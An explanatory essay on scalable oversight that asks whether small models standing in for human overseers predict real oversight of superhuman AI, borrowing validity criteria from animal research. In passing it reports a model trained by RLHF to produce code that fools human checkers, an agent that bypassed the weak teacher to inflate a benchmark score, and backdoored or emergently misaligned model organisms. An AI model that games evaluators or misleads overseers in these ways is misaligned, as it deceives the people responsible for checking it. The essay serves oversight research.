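# How to judge whether weak-model stand-ins for human overseers predict real oversight of superhuman AI

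## Why small models stand in for human overseers

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the work in question. The term also covers proposed methods for doing so. An overseer here is whoever judges or labels an AI system's outputs, whether a person or another model. Researchers want to know now which methods will let people oversee systems far more capable than themselves, but they cannot yet test this in full. Many instead run experiments in which a small language model, called a proxy overseer, stands in for the person and a larger model stands in for the superhuman system. The target is the situation these experiments are meant to predict, in which people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

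### The oversight problem

Developers train most current AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on which much of the later work builds, observes that RLHF is very effective as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. The paper's example of behaviour they cannot judge is an assistant writing a million lines of complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run.

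*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. Others they can't perform but can recognise when a machine performs them well, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot. In the hardest tasks, a person may read an answer and its explanation and still miss a subtle flaw. RLHF can handle tasks like the backflip, but it has no obvious way to deal with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

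Training can make the problem worse than a few wrong labels, because it moves a model towards whatever earns approval, whether or not it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this on a small scale in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first observed student programmers checking code, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset for that problem. This rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, nearly as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). After training, people approved the model's programs more often, although the programs were hardly more often correct. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

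Oversight of much stronger systems is hard to study in advance. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explained that no system then broadly exceeded human abilities, and that elaborate oversight methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome for the systems that did exist. This is changing, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warned that scalable oversight might not remain mostly theoretical for much longer.

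Even with a stronger system, researchers would face a second obstacle. They need the right answers to score an oversight method, and nobody can supply those answers when people cannot evaluate the work. Waiting for mistakes to show up in the world is a poor alternative if, as Burns and colleagues argue, even one failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic. In all the experiments described below, the researchers therefore pick a task whose answers they already know, keep those answers from the overseer, and make sure the overseer is worse at the task than the system it supervises.

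### Sandwiching, with people and without them

Ajeya Cotra proposed the first of these designs in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group stands in for humans overseeing a superhuman system, an existing model stands in for that system, and the more capable group, the experts, supplies the correct answers. Cotra's running example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give medical advice as good as clinicians would have gotten from it, without ever consulting a clinician.

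Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol. The model must perform badly on the task when simply asked to do it, but be capable enough that modest further training on good data would make it perform well. The non-experts may work on the model in any way they like, but without help from the experts or anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts see the result only then, and compare it with what their own careful supervision would have produced. Researchers repeat this cycle with different oversight methods, hoping to find one that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt without expert correction.

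Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two question-answering datasets replaced the experts. One dataset consisted of specialist exam questions. The other asked about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Even so, one participant in each of the two groups of five beat the model when working alone. The researchers left both out of the results because they no longer fitted the role of non-expert.

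Samuel Bowman, the paper's first author, also suggested in 2022 that some experiments could replace the human non-expert with a second language model, weakened so that it cannot solve the task on its own. He called this artificial sandwiching, and the main argument for it was speed. An experiment with human annotators usually takes several weeks to set up at a useful scale. Each item takes tens of minutes of concentrated work, and the instructions need many rounds of revision. With a model in the human role, a researcher who has a working setup can try a new strategy in a few hours. Researchers also have a somewhat wider choice of tasks, since a task only has to be too hard for some weakened model, though that model must still be good enough to make a real attempt at the human's part.

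Bowman acknowledged that using small models gives researchers no practice in working with actual people, or with the particular conflicts of goals that arise between people and AI systems. A more basic worry is that if the overseer and the system are a smaller and a larger version of the same assistant, it is unclear whether their goals differ in any interesting sense. If they differ only in ability, the weaker model's best strategy is simply to hand over the task and accept whatever comes back. An experiment on that pair could produce excellent results with no oversight at all, a policy almost no one would recommend for a system whose goals are in doubt.

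As a remedy, Bowman considered deliberately adding a conflict, for instance by instructing the stronger model to mislead in some cases. Debate already includes a conflict, but it limits the experimenter to adversarial methods. Bowman doubted how much one could learn without an explicit source of conflict, and continued to prioritize experiments with people.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

A year later Burns and colleagues dropped the conversation between overseer and system and kept only the labels. Their procedure has three steps.

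1. Take a small pretrained model (one that has so far learned only to predict text), train it further on the true answers to a task, and have it label a fresh set of examples. Its labels contain its mistakes.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the true answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

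The small model stands in for the human overseer and the large one for the superhuman system, and the researchers then test the models against true answers. For most tasks, these answers came from existing public datasets or from chess puzzles with a known best move. In one setting, they were human preferences between chatbot responses, taken from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. People therefore supplied the true answers in that setting, while a small model still filled the role of overseer.

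The hope is that the student can already do the task after pretraining, so the supervisor only has to indicate what the task is. The student might then get right even the cases that its supervisor got wrong. It might equally learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, because step 2 trains it to do that. The experiment therefore tests how a model generalises from poor supervision, whereas sandwiching tests whether people can produce better supervision with the model's help.

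OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described the setup as a simple analogy to a problem that nobody could yet study directly. Like Bowman's, the setup is practical because it works with any pair of models on any task with an answer key, and there are no human participants to slow the work. Burns and colleagues also listed ways in which the analogy might make the results look too good, including that future systems may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of smaller models.

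Two features of the procedure will be absent when people oversee superhuman AI. The weak supervisor learned its task from true answers, whereas people judging superhuman work will have had no such training. The researchers also checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard.

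Researchers still use this design, with variations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the student several weak supervisors and lets it learn which to rely on. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes criticisms of the strong model's answers, on the view that writing a useful criticism takes less skill than solving or judging the whole problem. Anthropic had AI agents work on improving weak-to-strong training methods, and stated explicitly that the weak model stands in for humans.

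### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 percent of test questions correctly, the student 75 percent and the strong ceiling 90 percent. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 15 of them, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, pointed out that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0.

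Because PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the weak supervisor again scores 60 percent but the ceiling is only 64, each point of student accuracy moves PGR by 0.25, so a student at 62 percent scores 0.5 and a student at 63 percent scores 0.75. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 62 percent is about 1.5 points. An error of that size shifts PGR by nearly 0.4, before counting the uncertainty in the other two scores. With the 30-point gap, it would shift PGR by only about 0.05. PGR is meaningless when there is no gap to recover, so EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets on which all three models had almost perfect scores.

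PGR also depends on how well the ceiling model is trained. If the researchers in the first example had trained theirs badly and it had reached 80 percent instead of 90, the same student would have scored 0.75 with no more correct answers. A high PGR also does not establish that the weak supervision produced the improvement. In Anthropic's study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified the entry. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same study, reports that the researchers chose a pair of models with a substantial gap between them, which at least avoids the small-denominator problem.

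### Debate and consultancy

Debate was proposed before the weak-to-strong experiment and keeps the overseer in the role of judge. In the version by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and only one can win. In their example about where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this single line of attack and reply, without surveying every destination. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues presented as something to test in each setting.

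*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed a human judge, but its experiment used a stand-in, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from the four or six pixels that the debaters revealed. Later experiments used a language model as the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) made the judge weaker than the debaters by withholding the story that the questions were about. The debaters could read the story, while the judge could see which of their quotations from it were genuine. The study also tested human judges.

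In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected that lacking access to a text is only one way a judge can be weaker. They added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge and debaters saw the same material, and the judge was often just a less capable model. In both papers, the stronger models stand in for the superhuman system, and the datasets' labels serve as the correct answers.

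The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a simulation of RLHF at its worst, where the humans giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Assigning sides creates the conflict that Bowman found missing between two sizes of one assistant, but the conflict is staged, because the model arguing for the wrong answer has been instructed to do so. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been through RLHF for honesty, which may make them poor liars. They therefore also analysed "open" versions, where the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would have given itself. They prompted existing models to play these roles and did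 not train any model by debate, whereas the original case for debate concerns models that have been trained at length to win.

### From the proxy to the target

Kenton and colleagues identified a key uncertainty: whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman AI. An experiment without people cannot settle this directly. Burns and colleagues suggested partially checking their own analogy by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar.

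Suppose a new training method raises PGR from 0.3 to 0.6 with a small model as the supervisor. This result is evidence about those two models on that task. Someone might also take it as evidence that the method will beat its rivals when people supervise, or even for the much stronger claim that people will recover about 60 percent of the gap. Medical researchers make a similar inference when they move from testing a drug in mice to giving it to patients, and they have a long record of finding out afterwards whether they were right. AI oversight has no such record yet, so we have to judge from the experiments themselves which claims about human oversight they support.

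## The criteria used to validate animal models, applied to proxy overseers

Researchers who study mental disorders in animals usually judge their models by three criteria that the psychologist Paul Willner proposed for models of depression in 1984. Their problem resembles that of oversight researchers. A rat cannot report that it feels hopeless, but researchers still want to learn from its behaviour which drugs might help people. No published work appears to have applied Willner's criteria to proxy overseers, so the application below is an untested proposal.

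### From symptoms to predictions

The first standards were practical. In 1964 the pharmacologist Paul Janssen listed eight requirements, including speed, simplicity and reproducibility, for the tests that laboratories used to screen new compounds. Belzung and Lemoine point out in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011) that most of these concerned internal validity, meaning whether an experiment supports its conclusion about the animals studied. The requirements barely addressed external validity, meaning whether the conclusion also holds for others, such as patients.

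In 1969, William McKinney and William Bunney made the first explicit attempt to set criteria for external validity. Belzung and Lemoine went back to the original paper and found five requirements, each given one sentence: symptoms reasonably analogous to human depression, behavioural changes that researchers could measure, agreement between observers, the same response to treatment, and a system that others could reproduce. Later papers often credit McKinney and Bunney with a different list, which requires the animal and the patient to share the same causes, symptoms, response to treatment and biochemistry. Lyn Abramson and Martin Seligman added similarity of cause only in 1977.

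McKinney and Bunney defined depression by what an observer can see, such as social withdrawal, slowed movement and weight loss, and set aside the despairing mood, as van den Berg explains in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (2022). Much of their evidence that an animal model was possible came from experiments on infant monkeys separated from their mothers. The infants first screeched and ran about, then became inactive, much as young children do when a hospital stay separates them from their mothers.

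Willner kept resemblance of symptoms as one of three criteria. One of the models he assessed was learned helplessness. Seligman gave some dogs electric shocks that they could not escape, while other dogs could escape theirs. Later, when all the dogs could escape, the first group passively accepted the shocks. Seligman interpreted this to mean that these dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. In the matching theory of depression, people become depressed because they believe they are helpless.

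*Predictive validity* means that what works or fails in the model also works or fails in patients. Willner defined it through drugs and gave four tests:

- Antidepressants of pharmacologically diverse types work in the model.
- The model gives no false negatives: drugs known to relieve depression do not fail in it.
- The model gives no false positives: drugs known to be useless against depression do not succeed in it.
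- Potency in the model tracks potency in patients.

Learned helplessness did well because various antidepressants reversed it and drugs known to be ineffective did not, although researchers had not tested every drug that might produce a false positive. Willner could not apply the potency test because the drugs in these studies differed too little in potency.

*Face validity* means that the model looks like the disorder. Willner wanted the animal to show symptoms that are specific to depression and occur together in some real group of patients, and to show none that clinicians do not see. He also wanted drugs to work in the animal only after repeated doses, or to work better after them, as they do in people. Helpless animals share many symptoms with depressed patients, but helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders, and Willner was unsure which group of depressed patients the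 animals resembled.

*Construct validity* is the hardest to define. Researchers must be able to interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human symptom unambiguously, the two must be homologous, and the symptom must have an established connection with depression. In other words, the model's results should have the same causes as the disorder. For learned helplessness, this depends on whether the dogs lie still because they expect nothing to work, and on whether such an expectation really causes depression. In the monkey experiments, infant monkeys and infant children showed similar symptoms, presumably from the same cause, but the connection with adult depression remains doubtful because Willner found no consensus on how depression in infancy relates to depression in adults.

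### A finer division, and objections

Belzung and Lemoine thought that Willner's criteria combined too many things. They described illness as a sequence in which early experience makes an organism vulnerable, a later event makes it ill, an internal mechanism then produces symptoms, and treatment may reverse them. They proposed a criterion for each point where the animal and the human could differ.

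- *Homological validity*: the species and strain are suitable.
- *Pathogenic validity*: similar early experiences and similar later triggers lead to the illness.
- *Mechanistic validity*: the same cognitive or biological mechanism produces the symptoms.
- *Face validity*: behaviour and biological markers are similar.
- *Predictive validity*: the same triggers bring the symptoms on, and the same treatments relieve them.

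These criteria are useful mainly because they separate mechanism from prediction, and a model can have one without the other. Removing the olfactory bulbs from a rodent's brain causes changes close to those in depressed patients, yet losing the sense of smell does not make people depressed. The reverse is true in panic disorder. Researchers know that lactate or caffeine can trigger attacks, and they can reproduce this in animals, but they know little about the mechanism.

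Belzung and Lemoine also held that similarity depends on what a thing means to the organism. A cat frightens a rodent and a bear frightens a person, so the two are equivalent in a model of fear. This matters for proxy overseers because they will never look much like people. A person with five minutes to read a long story and a language model that cannot see the story both lack information, and for some purposes that may be the only resemblance needed.

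Face validity has drawn the most criticism, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Sjoberg (2017), in *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, gives the example of a strain of rat used to model attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Like patients, these rats tend to take a small reward now over a larger one later. Studies suggest that patients do this to reduce their total waiting time. Researchers can't explain the rules of the experiment to the rats, so they can't tell from the rats' choice whether the motive is the same. Sjoberg calls it a false analogy to assume that because the two groups share one property, they must share another. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, add that standard rodent tests for depression rely on behaviours that people do not show at all. Researchers accept these tests mainly because known antidepressants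 change the behaviour, which is evidence of predictive validity rather than face validity.

Belzung and Lemoine collected six definitions of construct validity from different researchers. Some concern whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, and others concern whether a theory of the animal's behaviour matches a theory of the disorder. Researchers also disagree about which criterion matters most, with some treating predictive validity as the crucial one and others putting construct validity well ahead of it.

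Predictive validity has a clear meaning, but as Athéa and Heck note, researchers can confirm it only after the fact. An animal model's good record with one family of drugs supports its prediction about another drug in that family. The record gives much less support to a prediction about a drug that works in a new way, which is often the kind researchers most want to find.

Athéa and Heck's own framework has five steps. Researchers first state their question and their practical reasons for choosing an organism, such as cost. They then check how reliable the data are and how far the interpretation goes beyond them. Next they look for four types of similarity between model and target, in their structures, what those structures do, the phenomena that occur, and the effect of the same manipulation. They connect these similarities into an explanation so they don't rely on a list of coincidences.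 Finally, they weigh everything against the original question.

Two strains of mouse used to study Huntington's disease illustrate the last step. In both strains the striatum, a brain region that controls movement, shrinks as it does in patients. It shrinks early and fast in R6/2 mice, which suits short experiments, and gradually in zQ175 mice, which makes them better for studying how the disease develops. Athéa and Heck hold that a model can only be valid for a particular research question, not universally.

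Their second step is also useful for weak-to-strong experiments. They grade each interpretation as direct, indirect or presumed, and don't rate a similarity as stronger than the interpretations it depends on. The volume of a mouse's striatum is a direct measurement, while its anxiety is presumed from how long the mouse stays in the open arms of a raised maze. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student's score is a direct measurement. The claim that the student beat its supervisor because it already understood the task is an interpretation and needs separate evidence.

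### What would count as passing

If validity depends on use, a small model may be a valid stand-in for a person for some purposes and not others. A proxy could help a researcher choose which oversight methods to trial with people even if it got the size of every effect wrong. Forecasting how much of the performance gap people will recover is far more demanding. To explain why students outperform their supervisors, a researcher needs a proxy that shares the relevant causes, even if it ranks methods badly.

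To apply Willner's tests to screening, suppose researchers try ten methods with small models as supervisors and then with people. The proxy experiment picks out five methods, including three of the four that help when people supervise. Researchers relying on it would therefore miss one of the four useful methods and wrongly approve two of the six useless ones. This might be good enough for choosing what to try next, but it would be a poor basis for choosing the only safeguard on a powerful system.

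Passing the potency test would still not justify a forecast, because a forecast has to get the size of the gains right as well as their order. Suppose three methods raise PGR by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with a small model as supervisor, and by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 with people. The two sets of gains correlate perfectly, but the gains with the small model are five times as large.

The table gives a version of each criterion for the weak-to-strong experiment. Several rows mention tasks with known answers because researchers can already use people as supervisors on them.

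| Criterion | What would count as passing | Can researchers test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The small model and people make visibly similar mistakes, and a method's benefit lasts through the full course of training | Mostly, on tasks with known answers |
| Construct validity: the supervisor | Labels from people and from a small model, matched for accuracy, lead the same student to similar scores and similar mistakes | Yes, on tasks with known answers |
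| Construct validity: the student | The student outperforms both kinds of supervisor for the same reason, so that changing the suspected cause shifts both results alike | Partly; future students may learn differently |
| Predictive validity: triggers | Making the supervisor weaker harms the student by a similar amount whether the supervisor is a person or a model | Yes, within the range of ability that people cover |
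| Predictive validity: false positives | Methods that help small-model supervisors also help people | Only for people supervising on checkable tasks |
| Predictive validity: false negatives | Methods that help people also help small-model supervisors | Only for people supervising on checkable tasks |
| Predictive validity: diversity | The agreement holds for methods that work in quite different ways | Only for people supervising on checkable tasks |
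| Predictive validity: potency | Methods with larger gains under small models have larger gains under people | Only for people supervising on checkable tasks |

The matched-label test in the second row seems the most informative for the effort it takes. PGR accounts for the supervisor's accuracy but not for which questions it gets wrong. If two sets of labels are each 70 percent correct and the student does much better with one of them, accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers would then know that they must match the proxy to people on something besides accuracy.

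In his drug tests, Willner could check an animal model against drugs already known to work in patients and others known to fail. Nobody has a comparable list of oversight methods for superhuman systems. Researchers can draw one up only for a nearer target, people supervising current models on questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues suggest using children to supervise today's strongest models, which would provide evidence of this kind. A proxy whose results matched that list would have predictive validity for the nearer target, but extending the conclusion to superhuman systems would still take an argument about causes.

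Willner's requirement about repeated doses also has a counterpart in experiments with proxy overseers. Many rodent tests respond to a single dose of an antidepressant, whereas patients usually need weeks of treatment, and Belzung and Lemoine count this against the tests. In their work on chatbot preferences, Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels and measured their accuracy. They left for future work the step of training an assistant against those reward models, which would give it the chance to exploit their mistakes. A method whose benefit disappears under such training would look good in the short experiment but fail in practice.

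A method can also fail with a proxy for a reason that is irrelevant to human overseers. Belzung and Lemoine describe mice bred without the protein that an antidepressant acts on. The drug may do nothing for these mice, but that is not evidence against it. Similarly, if an oversight method requires the overseer to follow a long argument and the small model cannot, the method will fail in the experiment even if it would work for people.

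The two kinds of experiment could disagree for reasons other than a poor proxy. *Restoring comparative expertise to improve translation of animal models* proposes that some failures blamed on species differences may come from poor design and interpretation, such as modeling the wrong stage of a disease or measuring an outcome with little clinical relevance. In oversight experiments, researchers might have given people a different interface than the proxy, or scored them on different questions. The comparison has to hold the task fixed, because how well a method works varies a good deal between tasks. Burns and colleagues found that training through a series of intermediate-sized models helped on chess puzzles, but did little on language tasks and nothing for reward models.

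### The extrapolator's circle

Most of these tests compare the proxy with people who supervise current systems. Validating it against the eventual target, people overseeing superhuman AI, is a more basic problem, because researchers seem to need to know how the target works before they can show that the proxy resembles it in the ways that matter. If they knew that, they would not need the proxy. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this kind of worry about animal research in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

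If researchers assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, the inference appears more justified the less they know about the model and its target, because they can name fewer differences. Trott makes this point in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. It applies to oversight at present, where researchers could easily mistake a short list of known differences between small models and people for a close match.

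Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, how a cause leads to an effect in the model. They then compare model and target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Steps near the end of the chain are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects a later step. If the late steps match, researchers can leave many earlier ones unexamined. *Models and mechanisms*, which also argues for this method, adds that any solution should explain how an inference can be justified even when model and target differ in causally relevant ways, since they nearly always will.

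Steel's main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Population studies linked it to cancer in people, but researchers could not ethically test whether it was the cause by feeding it to volunteers. Instead, they compared how the three species metabolize it. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rat cells then developed a characteristic mutation that also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide.

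Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this does not escape the circle, because each comparison required human data, which in their view made the rats redundant. They also object that the human evidence came from laboratory samples and did not include clinical outcomes. But this second objection weakens the first, because laboratory samples could show what happens to human cells but not that a person exposed to aflatoxin will develop a tumour. The rats supplied the link from exposure to tumour, and the human samples gave a reason to think the link applies to people. Steel's method therefore seems to work here, as long as researchers can observe some part of the process in the target.

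Howick and colleagues have a stronger argument when they warn that researchers often misunderstand mechanisms. Doctors once expected certain drugs to prevent sudden death after a heart attack because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to fatal arrhythmias. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those taking one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 percent of those taking a placebo. The drugs had also acted through a mechanism that nobody had suspected, and a researcher who compared only the expected steps would have missed it.

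Steel's method has a particular problem with superhuman AI. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the chain starts with the supervisor's mistakes, continues through what the student learns from them, and ends with the student's answers to new questions, including ones the supervisor could not judge.

Researchers can compare people and small models at the first step today, because the people already exist. At the learning step, they can train current models on human labels and see whether the outcome changes as the models get larger, though a trend may not continue in systems built in other ways. At the last step, they cannot make the comparison once the answers are beyond human checking. This rules out Steel's shortcut of looking near the end of the chain, so researchers have to rely on the earlier steps, where a match is less reassuring because something may still go wrong later.

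Comparative process tracing is therefore more useful for rejecting proxies than for approving them. If small models and people make quite different mistakes, and experiments show that the difference changes what the student learns, researchers have good reason to distrust that proxy, as they did the mouse. If they find no such difference, the proxy has passed one test, but small models and people could still differ at the step researchers have not observed.

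A partial comparison might still set a bound. Trott reports that aflatoxin left fewer of its characteristic marks on the DNA of rats than on that of human cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a minimum for the effect in people. He cautions that this compares living rats with human cells outside the body. PGR from a proxy experiment could instead set a maximum. If future students will copy human mistakes more readily than current students copy those of small models, the proxy experiment should overestimate the PGR with people, provided that no other difference has the opposite effect. That condition seems hard to establish at present, so treating the proxy result as an upper bound is only a reasonable working assumption.

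### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Biologists start with an advantage because mice and humans have common ancestors. This makes it plausible, before anyone has measured anything, that a process found in one also occurs in the other. Athéa and Heck treat shared ancestry as a background assumption that does not guarantee similarity. For example, a single-celled relative of animals has a version of a gene that is important in animal synapses, but the protein it makes sits in the cell nucleus and does unrelated work.

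Unlike mice, small language models share no ancestor with people. They learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of error from it, but this is a hypothesis to test. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is closely related to the student instead. The models in the experiments of Burns and colleagues had the same general architecture and the same pretraining data. This similarity may itself affect the results, for instance if both models find the same questions hard, and a human supervisor would not be similar to the student in this way.

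Athéa and Heck describe a distinction some philosophers draw between surrogates, which stand in for something else, and exemplars, which are instances of what researchers want to understand. A mouse with an artificially induced human disease is a surrogate, while a fruit fly in a study of cell migration is an exemplar because cells do migrate in flies. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the small model is a surrogate for a person, and the large model that learns from its labels is an exemplar of a trained neural network. Results about how such networks learn from flawed labels should therefore be easier to generalise than results that depend on the labeller being like a person.

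The target is also changing, because AI developers may alter how they build and train their systems at any time. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how superhuman models would be built, and expected to revise their experiment as this became clearer. A proxy overseer may therefore need new tests with each major change in training, whereas an animal model that passes its tests can serve for decades because human metabolism stays much the same.

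Oversight can also change the model being overseen. Steel discusses a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Nearly everyone gained at first, but landowners then found it easier to harvest quickly with rented machines, and poorer villagers lost the wages they had depended on. An accurate study of the village before the project would not have described it afterwards. Likewise, an overseer who judges a model's outputs well may judge them less well once developers train the model to win approval, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

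Results can depend on the setting even when the people are alike. Howick and colleagues report that a nutrition programme greatly reduced severe malnutrition in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar one in Bangladesh had little success. The children's biology probably differed little. However, the Bangladeshi programme was aimed at mothers, while men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household, and families gave much of the food to other members. Human overseers will also work inside organisations, with deadlines and managers, which a proxy experiment leaves out.

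Oversight researchers have more control over their experiments than most animal researchers do. Their experiments are cheap, so they can repeat them many times, changing one feature of the supervisor, such as the kind of mistake it makes, while holding the rest fixed. They can also test several dissimilar proxies, and a method that helps all of them is more likely to help human overseers than a method that helps only one.

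Because proxy experiments cost little to run, someone can try hundreds of variants of a method against one proxy and will probably find a few that suit its quirks. Sjoberg describes how animal researchers tend to publish positive results and leave null results unpublished, and cites a comparison in which 73 percent of unblinded studies reported a significant result in favour of their hypothesis, against 21 percent of double-blind ones. Oversight researchers can guard against this risk by fixing the method in advance and testing it once on new tasks and models.

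### The parallel debate over AI "model organisms"

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology to describe a language model deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by flattering users or by acting badly whenever a hidden trigger appears. They test whether their tools for examining models can find the fault. The trained model stands in for a future system that might develop such a fault without anyone intending it. In 2026 several groups asked what makes such a stand-in valid.

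Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a model organism should reliably show the intended behaviour, remain as capable as the model it was made from, and produce natural-looking text and internal activity. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the behaviour occurred, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

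Wang and colleagues then re-examined 80 models that another group had trained to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models scored 85.7 percent as well as the original on a test of conversation, but only 46.7 percent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them on the same rules with a different method restored much of the loss. Wang and colleagues also tried the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Its ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

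Two model organisms can therefore behave equally badly and still lead researchers to different conclusions about the same tool. Proxy overseers may have the same weakness. Researchers usually describe a weak supervisor by its accuracy, but they might reach opposite conclusions about an oversight method when they test it with two equally accurate supervisors.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a result can fail to carry over even between two closely related model organisms. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Earlier work had suggested that different bad examples produce nearly the same internal pattern, which researchers could remove to correct the model. In the new study, researchers trained one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another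 on insecure code, then extracted the pattern from each. The medical copy misbehaved less when they removed its own pattern, but more when they removed the pattern found in the code copy. If a correction can backfire between two copies of one model, researchers have little reason to assume, without testing, that a method will transfer from a small model to a person.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for evidence that fits the claim, so a study that reports a behaviour needs less evidence than one that claims to have found its cause. They also rescored identical responses with different judging models and different treatment of borderline cases, and the rate of misaligned responses ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. In another experiment they trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent responses were still scored as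 misaligned. A study of emergent misalignment needs a comparison model trained on harmless data to show how much of the effect comes from the bad examples.

Weak-to-strong experiments can include a version of Willner's test for false positives with little extra work. The simplest version compares the student, which is trained on weak labels, with the same strong model asked to do the task without them. If the untrained model already scores as well as the student, the weak supervisor has added nothing to the score, however high the PGR.

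## How often animal results have predicted human results

Since the 2000s, several groups of medical researchers have tried to count how often animal results agree with what later happened to patients. Their main figures range from under 4 percent to 86 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they counted. Some groups included every treatment tested in animals, while others included only those that had reached patients. They also differed on whether a positive trial was enough to count as a success or the treatment needed regulatory approval.

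### The surveys

In 2006 Daniel Hackam and Donald Redelmeier examined 76 animal studies that seven leading journals had published between 1980 and 2000. *Bias During the Evaluation of Animal Studies?* reports that each had been cited more than 500 times. Randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, later confirmed 37 percent of the results and contradicted 18 percent, according to *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena*. Nobody had run such a trial for the other 45 percent. About two thirds of the results tested this way therefore held up. This probably overstates the success rate of animal research in general. Researchers keep citing an animal study when the treatment turns out to work, so the citation threshold may have favoured successes.

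Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that claimed to have found a promising new treatment or preventive measure. *Animal to human translation* reports that 16 of these interventions reached clinical trials and 12 had a positive result there. By 2002, regulators had licensed five, of which one was in common use. The success rate is therefore 75 percent if it measures positive results among the interventions that reached trials, or 1 percent if it measures common use among all 101.

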